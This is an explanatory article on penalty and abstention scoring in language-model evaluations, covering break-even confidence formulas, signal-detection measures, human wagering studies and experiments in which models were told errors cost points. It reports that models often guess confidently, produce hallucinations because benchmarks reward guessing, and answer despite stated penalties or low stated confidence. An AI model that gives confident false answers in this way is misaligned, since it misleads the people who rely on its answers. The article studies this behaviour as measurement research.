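# Rewards and penalties in language-model evaluations: can stakes make a model decline what it cannot do?

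## What it means to pay a model for correct answers and charge it for errors

A language model is a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it. Researchers test these models by giving them questions or tasks and counting how many they get right. On most of these tests, a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Some researchers instead reward correct submissions, penalize incorrect ones, and let the model decline without penalty. Declining, whether by turning down a task or by replying "I don't know", is called abstention. These researchers hope that a model will abstain where it would otherwise have failed.

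In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) told a model that it was a software contractor and showed it a small Python programming task. If the model accepted the contract, it earned $1 for code that passed every test and lost $1 for code that failed even one. If it declined, its balance did not change. The model had one attempt and was told to maximise profit. With its decision, it had to state how likely it was to succeed, as a percentage.

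A "payment" to a model is a line of text in the conversation, a notice that the submission was correct and has earned $1, followed by a running total. No money changes hands. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, ran a betting game in an invented currency called LLMCoin and points out that the model's weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine its responses) are the same in the betting and non-betting versions. Only the framing and the required form of the answer differ. A fictional incentive therefore has to work like any other sentence in a prompt. The model might respond by comparing its chances of being correct with the stakes, or it might respond only because talk of penalties tends to go with caution in the text it learned from.

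### The break-even confidence

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs λ points and abstention earns 0. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ.

Attempting beats declining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. For the $1 contract, λ is 1, so a model maximizes its expected profit by accepting whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The break-even confidence depends only on λ, the ratio of loss to gain, which is 3 for a contract that pays $5 and charges $15.

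| Penalty for an error (λ) | Break-even confidence | Expected score of an attempt with a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 |
| 25 | 96.2% | −1.6 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −9.1 |

The break-even points for large penalties are close together, near certainty. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the break-even point by forty percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 100 adds only nine. At high penalties, a model has to distinguish tasks it would solve 96% of the time from tasks it would solve 99% of the time, and a researcher needs hundreds of tasks to check whether it can.

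The formula can also give the penalty needed for a chosen break-even point. For a confidence threshold t, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a penalty of t/(1 − t) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose adding a line to each question that gives the threshold, the penalty and the zero score for "I don't know". Their paper pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 breaks even at about 67%. A penalty is stated if it appears in the prompt, and hidden if researchers apply it only when they score the answers, so the model has no chance to adjust to it.

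All of this assumes that a point lost matters as much as a point gained. People often give losses more weight, and a model's choices can follow the same pattern. If a $1 loss counts double, the $1 contract works as though λ were 2, and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. Declining a gamble with a positive expected payoff for this reason is risk aversion. It makes any refusal harder to interpret, because a model that declines a task at 60% confidence could be risk averse or just bad at applying the formula.

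### Three ways of offering the choice

In the contract design, the model accepts or declines a task before attempting it. It decides based on in-advance confidence, an estimate of success made from the task description alone. This is the useful kind of confidence for an agent about to do something expensive or hard to undo. It is difficult to measure in models that reason privately at length before replying, because they can solve a short task in their reasoning and then "predict" success. Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in their contract experiment to prevent this.

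In the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, the model gets a question and either answers it or abstains. The model can work out an answer before deciding whether to give it, so the decision can draw on after-the-fact confidence, the estimated chance that an existing answer is right. Researchers can also ask the model for that estimate directly. In one prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees its own earlier answer and is asked to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

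In a betting design, a model chooses how much to stake rather than whether to answer. In the game that Todasco ran, a model started with 1,000,000 LLMCoin and predicted whether *other* models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, staking between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. It could not refuse a bet, although staking one coin was close to refusing. Unlike a refusal, a stake can show degrees of confidence, and the larger bets were right more often. The model won 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, against about 74% of bets of 1,000 coins or fewer. Because these bets were about other models, they are weak evidence of whether a model can spot its own failures.

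Stakes are also harder to interpret than refusals, because how much to bet depends on the odds and on one's appetite for risk, as well as on how likely one is to be right. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models that bet on football matches. Grok's stakes rose closely with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85). Claude's fell slightly as its confidence rose (−0.20), because it bet more on unlikely results that it rated as more likely than the bookmaker's odds implied. This can be sensible when long odds pay well, but these bets tended to lose, and Claude was the only one of the four to finish with a net loss.

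### Measuring the decisions

A small invented example is enough to define the measures. A model faces ten coding tasks, of which it would solve five and fail five. Before attempting any of them it gives these estimates of success:

| What would happen | Confidence stated for each task |
|---|---|
| Solved | 96%, 94%, 92%, 88%, 80% |
| Failed | 85%, 72%, 70%, 68%, 65% |

The average estimate is 81% and the true success rate is 50%. The difference, 31 percentage points, is the model's overconfidence.

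The confidence estimates are still useful, because the solved tasks mostly have higher confidence than the failed ones. Discrimination measures this ordering. Of the 25 possible pairs of one solved and one failed task, the solved task has the higher confidence in 24. The exception is the pair with the solved task at 80% and the failed one at 85%. This fraction, 24/25 or 0.96, is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random estimates would score about 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

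So a model can be badly overconfident and still discriminate very well. By contrast, a model that gave 50% for all ten tasks would not be overconfident, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its estimates would be useless for choosing among tasks.

Now let the model accept every task on which its stated confidence is above the break-even point:

| Penalty (λ) | Tasks accepted | Of these, solved | Conditional accuracy | Total score |
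|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 83% | +2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 100% | +3 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The acceptance rate is the share of offered tasks that the model takes on, which is 100% in the first row and 60% in the second. Conditional accuracy is accuracy on only the tasks the model accepted or, in the question-answering design, the questions it chose to answer. It has to be read alongside the acceptance rate, since a model can reach 100% conditional accuracy by attempting almost nothing. At a penalty of 9, the model above makes no errors but passes up two tasks it would have solved.

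The first row shows how overconfidence can lower a score. Every estimate is above 50%, so at a penalty of 1 the model accepts every task and scores 0, even though its estimates order the tasks almost perfectly. Subtracting 29 points from each estimate leaves the ordering, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but reduces overconfidence to 2 points. The model then accepts only six tasks, and its score rises to +4. The original estimates already separated the tasks well and were simply too high. Barkan and colleagues report a similar situation, in which every model was overconfident but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance.

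### Exams that deduct marks

Teachers were already penalizing wrong answers this way a century ago. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources on the marking of multiple-choice exams and found 21 scoring rules. The rule that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a λ of 1, dates from 1920, and a rule with a λ of 3 dates from 1923. A 1930 rule gave 0.7 points for a blank and deducted a full point for an error, which puts the break-even confidence at 85%.

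The best-known rule, from 1924, has a smaller penalty. It deducts 1/(n − 1) points for an error on a question with n options. With five options, that is a quarter of a point, which the American SAT deducted until a redesign removed the penalty, as Inside Higher Ed reported. The break-even confidence is then 20%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly at random. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the example of an examinee who guesses at random on all 40 items of a four-option test. On average, 10 guesses are right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. Anyone who can rule out a single option should expect to gain by guessing. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) shows that under this rule, an examinee who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a blank. The penalties of 3, 9 or 25 in the table for language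 models are much larger. They give many honest best guesses a negative expected score, so abstaining can be the best choice.

Exam research also suggests that a blank may not mean the examinee couldn't have answered correctly. Frary recounts that for years examiners told examinees not to guess if unsure, and those who ignored the instruction were likely to outscore equally able examinees who obeyed it. Temperament also affects how many questions people leave blank. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 Dutch medical students from an exam that penalised errors and allowed blanks to one that did neither. Among students with similar scores on the first exam, those who had left more blanks generally did better on the second, which suggests that some had left questions blank that they could have answered correctly.

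In experiments with language models, the prompt often includes instructions as well as stakes. The contract prompt of Barkan and colleagues states the $1 penalty, but it also includes a warning that some tasks are very challenging and an instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". A model that declines more often after reading this may be deciding with the help of self-knowledge, meaning usable information about which tasks it will succeed at. Or it may show mere compliance, meaning that it changes its behaviour because it was instructed to, whether or not the change matches its ability.

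When a language model declines tasks to avoid a fictional penalty, its acceptance rate doesn't show whether it is drawing on knowledge of what it can do or only following the prompt. In the example above, at a penalty of 3, the model declined four tasks, all of which it would have failed, and scored +2. Suppose a second model could solve the same five tasks but responded to the warning by declining four at random. Its acceptance rate would also be 60%, but on average it would solve three of the six tasks it accepted and fail the other three, for a score of −6. Both models are more cautious under the penalty, but only the first declines the right tasks. The two explanations can also both be true, since a model might have usable information about its limits but act on it only when a prompt calls for care.

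## Theory: when declining pays, and what a decision to decline can reveal

If a test gives zero for both wrong answers and blanks, a model that maximizes its score never abstains. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use this fact to help explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with apparent confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", which always scores zero.

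Suppose a grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention. Then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which responses would earn the 1. Abstaining has an expected score of zero, while at least one other response has some chance of earning the 1 and therefore a positive expected score. A search engine doesn't change this, because the model still has an incentive to guess whenever a search fails to settle the question.

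In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below show what each model would have scored per 100 questions under different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
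| Score at a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score at a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts it behind gpt-5-thinking-mini. At a penalty of 1, both models would have done worse than a model that answered nothing. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, just short of the 50% needed to break even. That shortfall is hard to count as a fault in the model, because the penalties are hypothetical and it had no chance to adjust to them.

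The proof describes an ideal test-taker. To explain real models, Kalai and colleagues must also assume that developers train and select models for high scores on tests marked this way. They looked at ten well-known benchmarks (standard tests of models) and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank an abstention below a flawed answer. So the incentive exists, but it is less clear how much of the guessing it explains. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA, which suggests that a developer can produce a model that often declines even while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

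### Confidence targets and behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues call the threshold t in their proposed instructions a confidence target. A target of zero gives ordinary marking. They want to add these targets to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside hundreds of accuracy scores.

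Stating the target matters because no single model is best under every hidden penalty. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but a bold one answers whenever it is more than 50% sure and a cautious one only when it is more than 90% sure. The bold model scores higher under a hidden penalty of 1 and the cautious model under a hidden penalty of 9, so their ranking depends on a number that neither was given. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adapt and score highest at every setting. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies too much between users and applications, so Kalai and colleagues settle for targets that are somewhat arbitrary but known in advance.

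A model has what the preprint calls behavioural calibration if, at every target t, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above t and abstains on the rest. (The preprint's sentence has this backwards, with "I don't know" as the best reply *above* the target.) The model never has to state a probability. A researcher can audit its calibration by running the same questions under several targets and comparing the accuracy and error rates. At least 90% of the answers it gives at a target of 90% should be right. It should be right on between 50% and 75% of the questions that it answers at a target of 50% but declines at 75%.

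A model can pass this audit by knowing only its average accuracy. Suppose it is right on 60% of questions but has no idea which. It can answer everything at a target of 50% and nothing at 75%. Its behaviour is perfectly calibrated, like that of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. But it has no discrimination, so it can never pick out the questions worth answering.

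There is some reason to hope for more, because it can be easier to determine whether one can answer a question than to answer it, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to assess whether it can answer each one. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since it ignores hedged answers and treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely false.

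### Charging for errors and paying for abstention

Some researchers reward abstention directly instead of changing the penalty. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and an adjustable amount r for "I don't know". Answering pays when

p − (1 − p) > r, that is, when p > (1 + r)/2.

This is the same kind of rule as a penalty, written differently. Subtracting r from all three scores gives 1 − r for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −(1 + r) for an error. Dividing by 1 − r then gives 1, 0 and −(1 + r)/(1 − r). Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so a reward of r for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of

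λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Break-even confidence | Equivalent penalty (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.33 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 9 |

Jha and colleagues tried values of r from −0.95 to 0.3, so even their highest reward for abstaining corresponds to a milder penalty for errors than a 75% confidence target does. A negative r penalizes the model for declining, though less than for an error. On a question with four options, an r of −0.5 puts the break-even point at 25%, which is the chance that a blind guess is correct, so even a model that can only guess gains nothing by abstaining.

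Partial credit works the same way. If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t, then answering gives the higher expected score when p is above t. A test that gives 0.75 points for "I don't know" therefore sets the same threshold for answering as one that deducts 3 points for an error.

Two sets of scores with the same break-even point are equivalent only for a decision-maker that treats gains and losses alike. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −1. The break-even point is 50%, and it stays there if every score rises by one point, to +2, +1 and 0. Someone who counts losses double would answer only with at least 67% confidence under the first set. Under the second, 50% would be enough if they measure losses from zero, because no score is negative. A model that declines more often under the first set is reacting to the prospect of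 a loss, because nothing else has changed.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

A model's decision to decline depends on its estimated chance of success and on the threshold that estimate has to clear. Models can have a threshold even when no penalty is stated. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, abstained about half the time at a confidence of 77% when it was free to abstain. A score-maximizer would have roughly the same threshold if each error lost it 3.3 points.

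An acceptance rate mixes the two. Suppose four models face the same 100 tasks, and each could solve 50 of them. Model A accepts every task. Model B accepts 50 at random. Model C also accepts 50, most of which it can solve. Model D declines every task.

| Model | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | Acceptance rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 100% | 0 | −100 |
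| B | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 50% | +30 | +10 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

B and C have the same acceptance rate, but only C's choices depend on which tasks it can solve. At a penalty of 3, B scores much better than A only because it accepts half as many tasks when accepting loses points on average. Declining everything scores better still. If a model's success rate on the tasks it accepts is below the break-even point, it will gain on average by declining more of them, even at random. A rise in score under a penalty is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless the model also beats the better of two trivial policies, accepting everything and declining everything. C does this at both penalties. At a penalty of 9, it would score −50 if it kept accepting the same tasks, and D would then beat it too.

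Psychologists separate the two ingredients with signal-detection theory, which they use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to the question of when language models act. In the contract setting, a hit is accepting a task that the model would solve, and a false alarm is accepting one that it would fail. If H and F are the rates of each, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

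sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the model tells the two kinds of task apart, and the criterion measures how cautious it is. B accepts 50% of both kinds, so its d′ is 0. C accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 20% of the others, so its d′ is about 1.68. Both have a criterion of 0, so they are equally cautious and differ only in sensitivity. A and D are at opposite extremes of caution. Each makes the same choice on every task, so their choices don't show how sensitive they are, and D might know exactly which tasks it could solve.

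The same formulas show that C should become more cautious as the penalty grows, but only once the penalty for errors is large enough. If C becomes more cautious, with no change in sensitivity, until it accepts only 25 of the solvable tasks, it will accept on average 2.3 of the unsolvable ones. Its score then rises from +10 to about +18 at a penalty of 3, but falls from +30 to about +23 at a penalty of 1.

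Conditional accuracy has a different weakness, because it also depends on how good the model is at the tasks. C reaches 80% on the tasks it accepts, but so would a model that could solve 80% of all tasks and accepted tasks at random. The *gain* in accuracy from choosing is more informative. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models whose confidence carried more information about their correctness gained more accuracy when they answered only the half of the questions they were surest of (a rank correlation of 0.80). Their accuracy after this selection depended mainly on their accuracy before it.

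### How risk aversion moves the threshold

A model's attitude to risk can shift its threshold even if its confidence is perfect. Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, represent this attitude with a single number ρ, the weight of a gain relative to a loss. With a gain of 1 and a loss of λ, an attempt is worth ρp − (1 − p)λ, so it pays when

p > λ/(λ + ρ).

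A risk-neutral decision-maker has a ρ of 1, which gives back the usual break-even formula. Risk aversion means a ρ below 1.

| Penalty (λ) | Threshold if gains count double (ρ = 2) | Risk-neutral threshold (ρ = 1) | Threshold if losses count double (ρ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| 9 | 82% | 90% | 95% |

Only the ratio λ/ρ matters in this formula. A model that counts losses triple and faces a penalty of 1 makes the same choices as a risk-neutral model that faces a penalty of 3, so an experiment with one penalty cannot distinguish them. Misjudged confidence can also produce the same choices. If a model accepts a $1 contract that it has a 40% chance of completing, it may be risk-seeking, or it may be risk-neutral but estimate its chance at 55%.

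The problem is easier with several penalties. The odds of success at the threshold, p/(1 − p), equal λ/ρ, so if the penalty triples, the odds that the model requires should triple too, whatever its ρ. Risk aversion makes a model more cautious at every penalty, but in this simple version it doesn't change how the threshold responds to the stakes.

### The dispute over human wagers

Psychologists have already argued at length about what a bet reveals. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed that bets could show whether people are aware of what they know. Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* describes their patient G.Y., who had blindsight, meaning that brain damage had left him able to detect things he insisted he could not see. On 70% of trials he judged correctly whether a faint pattern was present. After each judgement he bet a small or a large amount on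 it at even odds, so he would have earned most by always betting high, but he bet high on only 48% of his correct judgements. The researchers took this to mean that he was unaware of being right.

They found something similar in healthy volunteers, who judged whether strings of letters followed a rule they had not been told. The volunteers were right 81% of the time, but they bet high after only 45% of their correct judgements and 32% of their wrong ones.

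*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) recounts Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher's 2008 objection that a low bet might show only a dislike of losing. When the choice is between staking 1 and staking 2, the larger stake increases the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount, so a risk-neutral person should bet high at any confidence above 50%. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains will bet low at 60% confidence, even though they know they are probably right. Schurger and Sher suggested letting people choose whether the bet is settled by their own answer or by something like a coin flip.

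*Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared three ways of measuring students' confidence on the letter-string task. One group bet one or two sweets on each answer, another said whether they were guessing or sure, and a third chose between relying on their answer and drawing one of two cards. The third group could win a sweet but never lose one. Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 65% to 71%, but the share of low-confidence choices was 63% with bets, 46% with verbal reports and 28% with cards. Students who were more averse to risk also appeared to know less about their own accuracy, but only when they bet. The groups were small, with risk scores for only 30 of the bettors and 20 of those who gave verbal reports. Still, students with roughly the same knowledge appeared more or less confident depending on what they could lose.

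The size of the bet also matters. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) asked thirteen people to judge whether a barely visible string of letters was a word, and then to bet on their judgement. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet ranged from £1 to £10. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after correct judgements, although they were just as good at recognizing words. Fleming and Dolan estimated that losses weighed 2.74 times as much as gains on average, and between 1.94 and 4.53 times for individuals. On a $1 contract, that average alone would raise the threshold from 50% to about 73%. They also cite work by Philip Higham on an exam that allowed blanks, in which a larger penalty lowered scores because examinees required more confidence before answering.

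Most of what Fleming and Dolan saw was also a change of criterion. But for the strings that were hardest to see, people also became worse at telling their correct judgements from their wrong ones. The d′ of their bets fell from 0.91 when the high bet was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10. High stakes can apparently impair people's judgement of their own answers as well as shift their threshold, so confidence and threshold are not fully separable, at least in people. An experimenter who varies the penalty for a language model should therefore measure discrimination again at each level.

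Loss aversion may not fully explain timid bets. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* measured each person's risk aversion separately and used it to predict their bets in a card game with good and bad decks. Risk aversion accounted for only part of the gap between good choices and timid bets. Colin Clifford and colleagues raised a different objection, that G.Y.'s results could arise even if his judgements and bets drew on the same visual evidence. Persaud replied that G.Y. would then have used that evidence well for the judgement and badly for the bet, which would be hard to explain unless he was unaware of it. This reply seems weak, because a person can apply a strict threshold to the bet and a neutral one to the judgement.

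Ferraioli and colleagues proved that the original bets measure awareness if and only if the person is rational, risk-neutral and free of prior expectations about what will appear. An experimenter who knows someone's attitude to risk can design payoffs that make honesty the single best strategy, but no one set of payoffs does this for every attitude to risk. The card method fits this result. A person with no idea of the answer has nothing to gain or lose by choosing the card, and Dienes and Seth had to tell people to choose it when they felt that it made no difference. A language model's attitude to risk is unknown beforehand, so the theorem is a reason to distrust any single payoff scheme for language models.

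Anil Seth made the more basic objection that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure awareness, also reports Rosenthal's view that once researchers control for the other problems, a bet is an indirect measure much like an ordinary confidence rating. The question for language models is narrower, because it concerns only whether a model has usable information about which tasks it will solve. This kind of self-knowledge does not require awareness, and a researcher can in principle detect it from choices alone.

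### Telling self-knowledge from compliance

Unlike the people in these experiments, a language model has nothing real to lose, so its refusals may be mere compliance. In the simplest case, as with model B, they have little to do with the particular task. A subtler kind of compliance could look like a sensible response to incentives. If a model has learned to be more cautious when penalties are larger, its acceptance rate will fall smoothly as λ rises, as the theory predicts for a good decision-maker, even if it picks at random which tasks to decline.

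A model might decline any task that looks hard, such as a long one or one about an obscure topic. These refusals count as self-knowledge in the sense used here because they help predict where the model will fail, but an outside observer could make many of the same predictions. To test whether a model knows something specific to itself, researchers can check whether its refusals predict its own failures better than they predict those of other models.

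A model that becomes more cautious when a user asks for caution is behaving as it should. The objection applies only to inferring better self-knowledge from more refusals, and three tests would help to support that inference.

Most directly, a model's refusals should concentrate on tasks it would fail. To check this, researchers must also make the model attempt the declined tasks in a separate run. Model C would fail 80% of the tasks it declined and only 20% of those it accepted, while B would fail 50% of each group. Luck does not plausibly explain C's result, since a model that accepts 50 of the 100 tasks at random will usually accept between 20 and 30 of the solvable ones, and C accepted 40. Luck is harder to rule out when a model declines only a few tasks. A model that declines three of these tasks at random has about a one in eight chance of picking three that it would fail.

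The threshold, expressed as odds of success, should also rise in proportion to the penalty. A risk-neutral model requires odds of 1 to 1 at a penalty of 1, 3 to 1 at a penalty of 3 and 9 to 1 at a penalty of 9. A model that counts losses double requires twice those odds, but its threshold rises in the same proportion. Apart from random variation between runs, a model that declines a task at a low penalty should also decline it at a higher one, and blind refusals would not follow this pattern. At a penalty of 0.05, the break-even confidence is below 5%, so a model that still declines tasks it usually solves is probably reacting to the mention of a penalty and not to its size. A model whose threshold ignores the stakes can still estimate its chances of success well. For example, it might attempt a task only when its confidence is at least 77%, whatever the penalty.

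Finally, both patterns should survive rewording. The researcher can replace dollars with exam points, or describe a penalty as partial credit for a blank, and can remove any instruction to decline when unsure. As long as the break-even confidence stays the same, a model that weighs its chances against the stakes should keep declining roughly the same tasks, apart from any shift due to loss aversion. The researcher can also keep the warnings and set the penalty to zero, so that declining gains nothing. If the model still declines, the warnings are causing it to. Stable refusals alone don't show that a model weighs its chances against the stakes, because model D declines everything under any wording.

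## Question-answering experiments: do models abstain more when told that errors cost more?

The simplest way to test whether stakes matter is to ask a model the same questions under several stated penalties for wrong answers and count how often it abstains. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did this with 11 models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Llama 3.3 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and 3, and Kimi K2. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 1,273 medical licensing exam questions (MedQA) and 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

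### Eleven models and penalties up to 100

Every prompt allowed the model to reply "I don't know". On the two multiple-choice sets, this was a fifth option after the four answers. The control prompt did not mention points. The other prompts added that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. They also included an instruction to give an answer that maximizes the model's expected reward.

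The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. On MedQA, none abstained in about 70,000 replies, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues call the models penalty-blind. They argue that training has rewarded any answer over no answer for so long that a prompt cannot undo the effect, and they then train models with the penalty included in the actual reward.

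Some of this flatness is reasonable. The models answered 85% to 96% of the mathematics problems correctly when the prompt stated no penalty. At a penalty of 5, the break-even confidence is 83%, so even the weakest model would gain on average by answering everything. At a penalty of 25, a model that is right 96% of the time and never abstains scores −0.04 per question, barely worse than declining everything. It loses heavily only at a penalty of 100, where it scores −3.04 per question. The mathematics problems are therefore a poor test of how models respond to small penalties.

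GPQA is a better test, because the models were right on only 24% to 74% of it, and some of them did abstain more when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% at a penalty of 100, a rise from 22 questions to 93. DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. GPT-4o never chose "I don't know" on MedQA, where the prompt had the same form, so whether it used the option depended on the questions. "Penalty-blind" is too strong a description of these two models, but their response was far too small. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, and GPT-4o still answered about four-fifths of the questions.

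Mohamadi and colleagues also give two examples of models reasoning about the penalty. At a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called a question about two salaries ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92, which the answer key counted as wrong. The key may be at fault, because the arithmetic gives 99,076.92 if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the question. In the other example, DeepSeek-R1 considered a penalty of 25 and declined a question about kittens that only required adding 7, 21 and 12. The examples show that models can reason about a penalty, but neither shows a model declining a question it should have declined.

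### Wrongly certain, or not using the penalty?

A model that is wrongly certain that all its answers are right would also answer regardless of the penalty, which would be reasonable given its confidence. To rule this out, experimenters need to measure the model's confidence as well as its abstention rate.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on a test called RiskEval. They told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, which went up to 100, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. The questions came from GSM8K, the hardest part of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Neither the abstention rate nor the stated confidence changed much as the penalty grew.

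They then used the break-even formula and each model's stated confidence to calculate what the model should have done. The table shows some results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that gets everything wrong scores close to −1, and a model that declines everything scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if the model had followed its stated confidence |
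|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The last two columns separate the two explanations. The difference between them is what the model lost by not acting on its stated confidence, and any remaining loss comes from confidence that was too high. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's loss came from not acting on its stated confidence, which averaged 51% when it needed to be at least 91% to justify answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave high confidence to many wrong answers, so about 60% of its loss would have remained even if it had followed its stated confidence perfectly. Both explanations are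 true, in proportions that differ by model. None of these models would have scored above zero by following its stated confidence, so on questions this hard, declining every question would have been at least as good.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not base its decisions on the confidence it states. GPT-5-nano's results on the school mathematics problems suggest that it didn't. Its average stated confidence there was only 81%, so at high penalties it should have declined nearly all of them. It answered instead, and scored slightly higher than it would have by following its stated confidence.

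The wording of the prompt may also have discouraged abstention. Wang and colleagues mentioned "ABSTAIN" in the scoring rule, but then asked the model for its best answer. In a second version, they told models to abstain if they were not confident enough. The results barely changed, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow a stated confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. It used 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct, and a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.04. Errors in the models' own confidence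 estimates cannot explain this result, because the prompt supplied the probability.

### Breaking the decision into steps

Larger models can apply such a rule, at least when deciding whether to guess is the whole task. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a game with four boxes, one of which held a prize. A random choice has a 25% chance of success, so opening a box raises the expected score if a win earns 8 points and a miss loses 1, but lowers it if a win earns 1 and a miss loses 4 or 8. Across 100 rewordings of the game, the models refused to open a box at least 97% of the time at the two unfavourable ratios, and at most 8% of the time at the favourable one.

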